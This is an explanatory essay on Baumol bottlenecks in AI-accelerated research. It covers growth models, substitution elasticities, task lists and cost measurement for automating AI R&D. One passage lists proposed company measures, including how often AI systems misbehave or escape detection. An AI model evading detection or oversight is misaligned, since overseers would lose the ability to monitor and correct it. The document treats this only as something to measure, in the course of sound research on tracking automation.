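# Baumol bottlenecks in AI-accelerated research

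## What a Baumol bottleneck is and how it could arise in research

A Baumol bottleneck is an essential task that improves slowly, so it comes to dominate costs and limit total output as the tasks around it get cheaper. The idea comes from the economics of growth. In research, AI systems now do some of the work at almost no cost, while people still do the rest. If the steps left to people cannot speed up, research as a whole may speed up far less than one would expect from the AI systems' abilities.

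### Baumol's argument

The economist William Baumol described the mechanism long before anyone applied it to AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two parts. In the progressive part, of which manufacturing is the obvious case, new machines and larger plants let each worker make more every year. In the other part the labour is more or less the product itself. His extreme case was live music: a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' labour, and critics and audience would object to any attempt to do it with less. (The usual retelling has a string quartet, which needs four players now as it did in Beethoven's day.)

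Wages in the two parts rise together, since musicians could otherwise take better-paid work. Suppose factory output per hour and wages both grow by 2% a year. The labour cost of an air conditioner then stays the same. The labour cost of a concert rises by 2% a year because output per hour doesn't grow, and it doubles after 35 years. This happens without any mismanagement, and economists now call it Baumol's cost disease.

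Some stagnant activities shrink because people buy less as the price rises. Baumol thought this had happened to fine handmade pottery and the upkeep of stately houses. But if people insist on the same number of concerts per air conditioner as before, workers must move from the factories to the concert halls. Baumol derived the economy's growth rate in this case as r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is productivity growth in the factories, t is time in years and K is the starting ratio of concert workers to factory workers. If one worker in ten makes music at the start and r is 2%, the economy first grows by 1.8% a year. After a century, 45% of workers are musicians and growth has fallen to 1.1%. After two centuries, 86% are musicians and growth is 0.3%, even though factory productivity still rises by 2% a year.

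A bottleneck must be essential as well as slow to improve. Handmade glass improved slowly but never held up the economy, because people could do without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones used a model to extend this argument to automated research, and wrote that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### One project as a list of tasks

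A hypothetical laboratory runs projects that each consist of seven research tasks: choose a question, design the study, build the apparatus or software, run the experiment, analyse the data, check the result, and get approval to use it. Each task costs $100,000, so a project costs $700,000 and an annual budget of $7 million pays for ten projects.

If AI does six of the tasks for $1,000 each and people still do the checking, a project costs $106,000. Checking accounts for 94% of that, up from 14%. The budget then pays for 66 projects. Making the six automated tasks free would raise that only to 70, because every project would still need $100,000 of human work. The speed-up can therefore never exceed a factor of 7.

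The figure of 7 rests on two assumptions, both open to challenge. One is that the laboratory can hire seven times as many checkers at the old wage. If only a handful of people can do the job, money does not help, and in the extreme case the laboratory still finishes ten projects a year. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes wages as given because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory but less safe when every laboratory in a field bids for the same few specialists.

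The other assumption is that each project needs exactly one unit of each task, so a team can't substitute one task for another. Real teams often can. When simulation is cheap, for example, a team can simulate a thousand designs and build only the best one, which gets more out of each expensive experiment. The most important thing to know about a bottleneck is how far such substitution can go, and economists have a measure for this.

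### How easily one task makes up for another

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes. An hour of one is as good as an hour of the other, so buyers choose whichever is cheaper. When σ = 1, halving the price of one input doubles its use relative to the other, so each input's share of the budget stays the same. When σ = 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and extra units of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones.

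Baumol's pattern occurs when σ is below 1. A task that gets cheaper then takes a smaller share of the budget, because people don't increase their use of it enough to offset the fall in price. Computers look like an example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now carries about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This evidence covers the whole economy, and σ could differ in a given field of research.

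A small calculation, part of which Benjamin Jones uses, shows why the value of σ matters. Two equally weighted inputs both start at 1, then the first grows while the second stays at 1. Each value of σ corresponds to a different way of averaging the two.

| Type of average | σ | First input at 10 | First input at 1,000 | First input without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 5.5 | 500.5 | grows without limit |
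| Geometric mean | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | grows without limit |
| Harmonic mean | 1/2 | 1.82 | 1.998 | stops at 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, whereas at 1 or above there is no limit. Most of the rise towards the ceiling comes early. With the harmonic mean, for example, the first tenfold improvement in one input delivers 82% of the total possible gain.

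The limit of 2 holds only if the second input stays at 1. If the laboratory at first spends half its budget on each input and then moves all its money to the second as the first becomes free, the second input doubles and the harmonic mean tends to 4. An estimate of a ceiling therefore means little unless its author says whether the amount of human work or the budget stays fixed.

### Weak links

The standard argument for expecting σ to be low in research starts from the 1986 Challenger disaster. The space shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on cases like this. He gives each worker a quality between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task, and multiplies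 the qualities together. Seven tasks at 95% each leave about 70% of the value, while six perfect tasks and one at 50% leave half. On Kremer's assumptions, a firm can't make up for low quality by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

A weak link is an essential task whose low output limits the output of the whole. Research seems to have many weak links. For example, a flawless analysis of contaminated samples is worth nothing, and so is a flawless experiment on a question that someone settled years ago.

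But the O-ring theory proves less about speed than people tend to think. A product of qualities behaves like the geometric mean, the case of σ = 1. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, but a factor that keeps growing can raise the product without limit. Kremer's output has a cap only because quality cannot exceed 100%. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, also splits research productivity into four stages (finding questions, finding ideas, finding designs, and testing), multiplies them, and concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole pipeline. In a strict product, however, a thousandfold gain in design would raise research productivity a thousandfold, no matter how slow testing was.

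His own example from medicine fits a σ below 1 much better. AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take ten years or more and cost about $2 billion per drug, so the constraint has moved from design to testing. Sensitivity to failure is a reason to think that σ is no higher than 1, as Benjamin Jones also concludes. Showing that there is a ceiling takes further evidence, because a ceiling requires σ to be strictly below 1.

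The past automation of research tasks is one such piece of evidence. Aghion and colleagues list typing, fetching data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes among the tasks already automated in whole or in part. Benjamin Jones, an economist, notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

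### From research effort to knowledge

The matrix example has a second possible explanation, and to see it one needs the idea production function. This is the formula that turns research inputs and existing knowledge into new knowledge. In the version that Benjamin Jones uses, it amounts to:

new knowledge per year = a constant × (existing knowledge)^φ × the combined output of all research tasks

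The combined output is an average of the kind in the table above, so the last term depends on σ. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, for example by providing new instruments and methods. If φ is negative, later discoveries are harder because the easy ones have already been made, which economists call "fishing out". At φ = 0 the two effects cancel, and the same effort adds the same amount of knowledge every year.

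Constant research effort sustains constant percentage growth in knowledge only when φ = 1. When φ is below 1, steady growth needs ever more research input. Benjamin Jones interprets the existing evidence as putting φ below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip. Jones and Tonetti use a value of −2 for the American economy. At that value, each doubling of knowledge cuts the yield of a given research effort to a quarter of its previous level and the resulting growth rate to an eighth.

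This affects how long a speed-up lasts. If AI causes a one-time, permanent tenfold increase in the combined output of research tasks, and φ is −2, the growth rate of knowledge also rises tenfold at first. It falls back to its starting rate by the time the stock of knowledge has slightly more than doubled, even though no task is a bottleneck.

It also weakens the inference from the matrix. Fast computers could coincide with slow progress because σ is low and human judgment is the bottleneck, or because the remaining questions in economics grew harder even as computers helped a great deal. A field's overall progress cannot by itself distinguish these explanations. Doing so requires either a direct estimate of σ or a separate measure of how hard new ideas have become to find.

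### Shares of tasks, costs and time

Much confusion about bottlenecks comes from conflating three percentages. "AI does 80% of the research" might mean 80% of the tasks, or tasks that account for 80% of the spending or 80% of the calendar time, and these percentages can differ widely.

The automated share is the fraction of tasks that machines do, so it depends on how finely someone divides the work and doesn't measure cost. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023, yet capital (machines, software, buildings) received only 42% of the income. The 81% is rough, since it comes from asking ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over, but theory still predicts a gap in this direction. In Benjamin Jones's model, the machines' share of spending can never exceed their share of tasks, because a laboratory uses a machine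 only where it is at least as cost-effective as a person.

The cost share of a set of tasks is the part of the budget spent on them, and it changes as machines improve. Labour receives about two thirds of spending on research and development in the United States and other rich countries. Jones supposes, for illustration, that machines do half the tasks for the remaining third of the money, with σ at 1/2. His formula then implies that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at their tasks. If machines became 10,000 times as cost-effective as people while still doing half the tasks, people would receive 99% of the budget.

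Elapsed time can be much longer than working time. An ethics board may spend two days of work on an application that waits eight weeks in a queue. The wait adds little to the cost, and a laboratory with other projects may lose little output. But where each experiment builds on the result of the last, the queue limits the pace of research, and spending more elsewhere doesn't shorten it. When tasks run in parallel, shortening one saves time only if it was the longest. Amdahl's law, the rule in computing for how much a faster part speeds up a whole program, uses shares of time, so applying it to shares of tasks gives a meaningless answer.

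The tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up research only when σ is below 1. The level of the limit depends on σ and on those tasks' share of costs or, where the work has to run in sequence, on their share of elapsed time. How long the limit lasts depends on how soon machines take over those tasks too.

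## What Aghion, Jones and Jones showed about essential tasks

In 2017 Aghion and colleagues combined Baumol's argument with the economist Joseph Zeira's older model, in which machines take over one task after another. Zeira's model implied that growth and capital's share of income should both rise with automation, but neither rose for most of the twentieth century. Setting σ below 1, as Baumol's pattern requires, removes much of this discrepancy. They first developed the model for ordinary goods and then applied it to research.

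### The model for goods

Output comes from a large number of equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them, the automated share, and people do the rest. One unit of machinery can replace one worker in an automated task but is useless in any other task. Output equals a general productivity level, A, times an average of the work that goes into each task, and σ determines the type of average.

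Suppose that K units of machinery and L workers spread evenly over the tasks open to them. Each automated task then has K/β machines and each human-held task has L/(1−β) people. The average, or effective input, is:

effective input = [β·(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Collecting the powers of β and of 1−β gives:

effective input = [β^(1/σ)·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

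When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term containing K shrinks towards zero as machinery becomes abundant. Only the human term remains, and its exponents simplify:

effective input → L·(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves that no other way of assigning people and machines to tasks can beat this limit. (The original papers write ρ for (σ−1)/σ. The published chapter by Aghion and colleagues also misprints the key condition as ρ > 0, which would put σ above 1. Charles Jones has since corrected it on his online copy.)

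At σ = 1/2 the expression reduces to 1/(β²/K + (1−β)²/L). If machines do half the tasks and K is very large, effective input is about 4L, four times what the same people could achieve alone. A factor of two comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the others, which doubles the number of people on each. Another factor of two comes from the averaging, since half the tasks no longer limit output. If the displaced people can't do the remaining work, the gain is twofold instead of fourfold. The model assumes they can, which is a strong assumption for research because someone who used to clean data may not be able to design trials.

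The formula also shows that we can infer little from the automated share without knowing σ. In the laboratory where people still do one task in seven, the ceiling is 7 if σ is 0, as before, but 49 if σ is 1/2.

How close output gets to the ceiling depends on the supply of machines. Automating another task raises output only if there are more machines per automated task than people per human task. Otherwise, it spreads the machines too thin. Tadepalli applies this to AI research, where computing power takes the place of machines. Suppose a company's computers can run AI systems equivalent to three times its human researchers. Automation then stops helping once it covers 75% of tasks. Effective input at that point is 4L, the sum of people and machines, although the ceiling for 75% automation at σ = 1/2 is 16L.

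### Automating more tasks and improving the machines

Counterintuitively, when σ is below 1, automation acts as though it made people more productive and machinery less productive. At σ = 1/2, going from 50% to 90% automation raises the multiplier on L from 4 to 100 and lowers the multiplier on K from 4 to 1.2. This happens because people concentrate on fewer tasks while machines have to cover more.

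This helps with an old puzzle in growth theory. According to a theorem by Hirofumi Uzawa, an economy can grow at a constant rate with stable income shares only if technical progress works as though it made only people more productive. Yet most visible progress consists of better machines. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and labour still earns about two thirds of all income even as the share of tasks done by people falls towards zero. But automation is the only kind of progress in the simulation, so machines never get better at tasks they already do.

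Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, dropped that restriction. In their framework, machines both take over new tasks and become more productive, and together these changes can produce steady growth. In the earlier model, automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, while making existing machines better lowers it, because σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues had noticed that the two effects could cancel, but they thought this looked like an unlikely coincidence and left it to later work.

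The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. The table shows effective input as a multiple of L, calculated with the σ = 1/2 formula.

| Automated share | Machinery equal to 10 times the people | Machinery equal to 1,000 times the people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 92.5 |

A hundredfold improvement in machinery raises effective input by about 10% when machines do half the tasks and multiplies it by more than eight when they do 90%. Jones and Liu list the limited effect of computing on the wider economy among the puzzles their framework can address. The top row suggests this could happen because computers got vastly better at arithmetic after it had stopped being scarce.

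### The same tasks in research

For research, the authors put the same average into the idea production function. Ordinary goods now need only people and knowledge, machines work in research, and A stands for the stock of knowledge. If machinery is abundant, then apart from a constant:

growth rate of knowledge = L·(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)) / A^(1−φ)

Here L is the number of researchers, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call S. The growth rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator of this fraction grow at the same rate, and that condition determines the long-run growth rate.

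Aghion, Jones and Jones took σ to be below 1 in research because there is no historical sign of the explosive growth that a σ above 1 would produce. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating ordinary machinery would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without automation. But this inference is about research as a whole over long periods, so σ could still be above 1 in a single field.

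### If the human share stays fixed

Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks at once and then no more. With abundant machinery and σ = 1/2, effective research input rises a hundredfold. After that, it grows only as fast as the number of researchers, at a rate n. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if research input grows (1−φ) times as fast as knowledge, so long-run growth is n/(1−φ), the same as before AI. If n is 1% a year and φ is −2, knowledge grows 0.33% a year.

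The gain is permanent but happens only once. At this value of φ, a hundredfold increase in research input makes knowledge about 4.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been, a factor of 100^(1/(1−φ)).

If a fixed set of tasks stays with humans, growth cannot be permanently faster, but it can be much faster for a decade if machines are abundant from the start. In this example, knowledge grows at 33% a year at first, and the rate is still 3.2% after ten years and 0.8% after fifty. By the tenth year, knowledge is already 2.2 times what it would have been without AI.

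### If the human share keeps shrinking

Now suppose the share of tasks left to people falls by a constant proportion g each year. With g at 5%, people do about 8% of the tasks after fifty years and 0.7% after a century. They never reach zero. The number of people on each remaining task keeps rising even if the number of researchers doesn't, and long-run growth becomes:

growth rate of knowledge = (n + g/(1−σ)) / (1−φ)

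With n = 1%, g = 5%, σ = 1/2 and φ = −2, the numerator is 1% + 10% and the denominator is 3, so knowledge grows by about 3.7% a year, eleven times the rate without automation. The table shows how much this rate depends on σ when the other numbers stay the same.

| σ | Growth in effective research input | Growth in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.0% |
| 1/2 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 3/4 | 21% | 7.0% |

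These rates hold only if machinery grows faster than the effective input of the researchers, a condition that Aghion and colleagues state in a footnote. In the middle row, machinery must grow by more than 11% a year. Aghion and colleagues note that their model meets the condition if φ is positive, for example. The model does not meet it at φ = −2, because machinery comes from saving a fixed share of ordinary output, and output would grow by only 4.7% a year even if knowledge grew by 3.7%. Machines would then become the scarce input, and growth in knowledge would settle at n/(−φ), or 0.5% a year.

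The 3.7% figure therefore depends on a supply of machines that improves for reasons outside the model. Computers have easily improved fast enough. Aghion and colleagues compare the Colossus of 1943, which performed 500,000 operations a second, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which performed 90 million billion, an increase of more than 40% a year. It is less obvious that microscopes, reactors or laboratory robots could sustain 11%. In a field that needs a lot of equipment, the equipment could limit growth even as people do a shrinking share of the tasks.

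### If machines do everything

Once no task needs a person, σ stops mattering in this model and growth can become explosive. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two forms. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

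Fully automating goods production leads to a Type I growth explosion even if research is not automated, provided knowledge keeps growing. Machines can then build more machines without human labor, and each advance in knowledge speeds this up.

Full automation of research alone gives Type II, but only if φ is above zero. Under the simplifying assumption that machinery grows in step with knowledge, the explosion arrives after 1/(φ × the starting growth rate) years, which is 100 years if growth starts at 2% and φ is 0.5. If φ is −2, there is no explosion, and long-run growth rises from 0.33% to the same 0.5% as before, because the people who make goods still limit how many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach the same ranking in their review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*: automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas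 automating research and development might not.

If machines do every task in both goods production and research, there is a Type II explosion whatever the value of φ. This follows from an example in which Aghion, Jones and Jones set σ to exactly 1. In its simplest version, the automated share b is the same in both sectors, and growth explodes when b is greater than (1−b)(1−φ). At φ = −2 the threshold is 75%, so an economy that automated 80% of its tasks would explode. At any σ below 1, an economy that stopped at 99% would get only a larger one-off gain.

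Aghion and colleagues also warn that machines may never master some essential task, in which case the human share stays fixed, and that new ideas may become too hard to find. An AI system could perhaps take in far more of the existing literature than any scientist, but, they write, "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Another obstacle is that a fully automated task can still be slow. This matters more for research than its place in the paper suggests. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face limits set by thermodynamics. If AI made some tasks infinitely productive, the rest would determine output, whether people or machines performed them. A six-month corrosion test, for example, still takes six months when a robot runs it. Full automation therefore removes the limit only if the automated tasks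 can also speed up.

The last obstacle concerns incentives. In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones model innovations that each need a step by machines and then a step by people. As the machine step gets faster, each innovation is replaced sooner, so the profit from the human step falls. In the extreme case, nobody funds the human step and growth gradually stops. This argument applies to research done for profit and is weaker where governments or charities fund the work.

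### What two reviewers made of it

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two reports on the paper in 2023. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave it 80 out of 100 and rated it worthy of a top field journal. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave it 92 and rated it worthy of the highest class of journal. Both gave its methods 80, but for advancing knowledge Benzell gave it 75 and Trammell 90.

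Benzell admired the model and the classification of explosions, but found the later discussion of firms disorganised. He objected mainly to the fixed saving rate. In his own work, the young save out of their wages and the old spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so investment can fall, in some cases by enough to reduce output. This doesn't affect the ceiling, which already assumes unlimited machinery. It does matter for the case where the human share shrinks, because growth there depends on machines being added fast enough. The objection seems weaker for the explosive cases, because Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how investors trade present against future spending, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

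Trammell thought the goods model deserved a place in most introductions to growth theory because it reconciles automation with past steady growth. He also found the paper unusually careless. One of its authors had already corrected five errors online, and Trammell found five more in his review. A later correction concerns the last step of the proof for the σ = 1 example, for which he supplied a sound replacement. None of the known errors overturns the central conclusions.

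His larger complaint was about emphasis. The paper implies that automating both goods and research always leads to an explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. He thought this could have been the headline, but the authors never quite state it and end with the obstacles. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all the points in both reports.

### What the model takes as given

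Trammell also objected that the pace of automation, g, is set from outside the model. Better technology presumably allows machines to take over more research tasks, so g should depend on the growth of knowledge. For some parameter values, he points out, that feedback makes growth explosive even though machines never do everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones had acknowledged the gap, writing that the outcome would depend on detailed assumptions about automation and that they had no strong views on which to make. Jones and Tonetti have since built a model in which automation does depend on technical progress.

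The model also does not specify which tasks are essential. All tasks have equal weight, and each is either fully automated or not automated at all, so the result would be the same if machines took over judgment next year and people kept pipetting for a century. Anyone who cites Aghion and colleagues as evidence that human judgment will hold back AI research is adding their own assumption that judgment is the bottleneck.

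The list of tasks in the model is also fixed. Aghion, Jones and Jones mention an alternative from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the automated share never rises. Something like this could easily happen in research. If AI systems write a thousand papers a week, somebody may have to take on the new job of deciding which to read.

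## Listing the tasks left to people and measuring how strictly they limit output

The model by Aghion and colleagues assumes a fixed list of equally important tasks and takes σ as an input. Applying it to a real field requires listing the actual tasks, finding the cost of each, and measuring σ. Most recent attempts to do this study AI research itself.

### Choosing the output

The list of tasks left to people depends on what counts as the finished product. Benjamin Jones gives examples that range from working out the structure of one protein, to producing a drug for a particular cancer, to raising average lifespan. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does most of the first job. It does only one of many tasks in producing a drug, because researchers must still find a compound that acts on the protein and test it in cells, animals and people. Assuming that AlphaFold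 speeds up drug development as much as it speeds up working out protein structures would greatly overestimate its effect.

Following a real project from start to finish helps to list the tasks, because the ones people forget are often administrative. Jones describes an economics study that uses confidential US government records. The researchers choose a question and a method, get approval from the Census Bureau, arrange access to a secure data centre, learn how the databases work, write the code, check the results, and complete a disclosure process before they can publish. AI can write the code, but three of the seven steps (approval, access and disclosure) depend on the government's permission.

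### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its task descriptions are too vague for studying AI research. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, the first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything the job involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a more precise list, with over sixty tasks in six phases. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company sorted the work of its own AI agents by phase.

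| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, their use by the public, and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

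Each phase is divided into smaller tasks. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the public service stable. Epoch AI split a task whenever machines might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This is a good rule for finding bottlenecks, because a half-automated task listed as a single item hides the part that people still do. But the rule requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so people with different forecasts would write different lists.

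Epoch AI also rated AI's contribution to each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the researchers' own opinions, which they call quite subjective.

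The growth model treats each task as either automated or not, so only a rating of 5 clearly counts as automated. A task rated 4 is best entered as two tasks, one for the work AI does and one for the supervision people do, and each needs its own cost.

### Testing which tasks AI can do

Epoch AI's ratings aren't based on tests, but PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, shows how tests could replace them. In PaperBench, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI divided this work into 8,316 tasks that a grader can mark separately, or about 416 per paper, and measured the success and speed of both people and AI.

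Jones proposes using such data to measure the automated share, which is the fraction of tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply than a person. The best system of early 2025 could do 21% of the tasks. That figure is long out of date, but the method still works with newer systems.

Comparing costs means comparing the cost per success. Suppose a person needs five hours at $100 an hour to reproduce one result, while an AI system charges $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $500 with the person and $20 with the AI system, a 25-fold advantage for the AI system. If someone has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the AI system's cost per success rises to $220 and its advantage falls to 2.3-fold. Leaving out the checking would overstate this advantage more than tenfold.

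PaperBench tests only part of research. Each paper already exists, so somebody has chosen the question and found an approach that works. A perfect score would be strong evidence that an AI can build and run experiments, but almost no evidence that it can handle the "decide" phase.

An average score can also mislead. A score of about 20% could mean that AI replicates four of the 20 papers completely, so those four no longer need people, or that it does a fifth of the work on every paper, so all 20 still need them. Jones argues more generally that averaging test marks treats tasks as perfect substitutes, which is reasonable for an exam but not for the design of a rocket. When σ is low, failures should count for much more than successes.

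### Finding out what the tasks cost

Measuring a bottleneck requires knowing what each task costs, and outsiders know very little about these costs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the public figures for AI companies. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, according to one estimate. Another estimate is that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of released models. They found no data on the computing power that runs AI systems as research workers, although this is the main cost of the tasks that AI does.

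These figures divide spending by type of input, not by task, so we can't tell from a company's salary bill how much pays for choosing projects and how much for fixing code. But they show why the list needs a separate column for equipment. Running an experiment on thousands of chips for a month isn't human work, but it would still cost money with a smarter AI system.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures that AI companies could collect to track automation and how well people still oversee it. Six of them would help most in listing tasks and costs.

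| Measure | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, using software that classifies what is on the screen | Misses thinking done away from the computer |
| Staff surveys | The speed-up that researchers report for each type of task | People misjudge their own gains |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as whether to launch a training run | Researchers may understate it |
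| Use of computing power | Amounts for training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies may use different categories |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Also rises with bigger training runs |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The other eight cover AI's scores on research tests (alone and compared with people), gains in computing efficiency, the number and performance of researchers, and how often AI systems make errors, misbehave or escape detection. Companies have begun to publish some of this. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and the resources used.

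Time tracking looks like the most useful way to find the tasks still left to people. The proposed software would separately record time spent writing code, directing an AI assistant, and reviewing its output. If researchers moved from writing code to directing and reviewing, the record would show both that AI had taken over the coding and what people now did instead.

The capital share is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people. But when σ is below 1, it falls as AI gets better at tasks it already does, for the reason Jones and Liu give. So a company could go through both changes at once and report a flat capital share. An analyst needs the share of tasks as well as the share of spending to distinguish this from no change.

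Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could do almost everything while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limited the pace. Most of their measures would then show a high level of automation even though research had not sped up much. If AI automated that activity too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed. The overall level of automation is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research when a single bottleneck remains, so the analyst has to look at individual tasks.

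### Ways to get the list wrong

An AI system can complete a task and still depend on a person along the way. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Listing such tasks as automated hides the human work in them. The opposite mistake is to count a step as a bottleneck just because a company's rules require a person to do it. If a person must approve every change but clicks "yes" without reading, the approval takes almost no time and doesn't limit output.

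Another mistake is to treat a count of tasks as a share of costs, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. Epoch AI divided tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely than other tasks because experts disagree about them. That alone raises the fraction of tasks that people still appear to do.

Shares of working time are more informative, but they change as automation proceeds. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants described forming a hypothesis as quick and implementing it as slow, and considered both crucial. Judged by time alone, hypotheses would seem to hardly matter. If AI made implementation almost instant, forming hypotheses could take up most of the researchers' day, even though they were no slower at it.

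The list can also miss new tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers vastly improved some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. One reason may be that new tools create new work for people. Surveys about existing tasks miss this work. Chan and colleagues give the example of researchers spending much more time reading AI systems' logs.

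Jones and Tonetti point out that when σ is below 1, adding an essential task can reduce output, because people and machines have to be spread over one more task that nobody can skip. In the hypothetical laboratory where people did only the checking, a project cost $106,000 and the annual budget paid for 66 projects. If the large number of AI results also made it necessary to pay someone $50,000 per project to sort them, the budget would pay for only about 45.

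Tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers may not need to write memos for each other if they can communicate in other ways. An old list may therefore overstate the remaining human work as easily as understate it.

### Estimates of σ from research teams

Once the tasks are listed and their costs are known, σ still has to be estimated. The most direct way is to observe projects in which the amount or quality of one input varies and see how the output changes. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this in 2019 with the members of research teams. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and compared the impact of teams with that of their individual members.

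Jones reports that σ was below 1 in every field. In the median field θ, his measure of how strictly tasks bind, was about −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5 because θ equals (σ−1)/σ. At that value, a team's result is the harmonic mean of its members' strengths. Two equally important members with strengths of 1 and 9 would have a harmonic mean of 1.8, compared with an ordinary average of 5, because a strong partner raises the harmonic mean only a little when the other is weak.

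This estimate covers the widest range of research of those available, but it measures how well one person can make up for another. Coauthors often do overlapping work, so one can sometimes fix the other's mistakes, whereas excellent statistical analysis can't make up for a missing permit. If that difference matters, σ may be lower between tasks than between people.

### Estimates from the whole economy

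In their study of American growth, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and also tried other values. They didn't estimate it from research data. They based their choice on the falling share of income that goes to computers and on a large body of work on how easily firms substitute machinery for labour. In a review of that work, Gechert and colleagues (2022) argued for an average elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite somewhat higher estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021) and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025).

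These numbers measure substitution between machines and labour, whereas σ describes the tasks themselves. When machines become cheaper, a firm can use more of them in tasks that are already automated, and it can also automate more tasks. The measured substitution includes both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper bounds on σ.

That reasoning is sound for the economy as a whole, but most of the evidence behind it comes from activities such as manufacturing. A mathematics department may have more freedom to rearrange its work than a car plant, and a clinical trial may have less. The value of 0.3 is a sensible starting assumption for research, but it was not measured there.

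### Compute and labour in AI companies

In AI research, the scarce input may be computing power (compute) instead of people. Even if AI systems could replace every researcher at an AI company, they would still have to test their ideas on chips, and the supply of chips would not grow immediately. If σ between research labour and compute is below 1, the lack of chips (the compute bottleneck) would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers the company ran.

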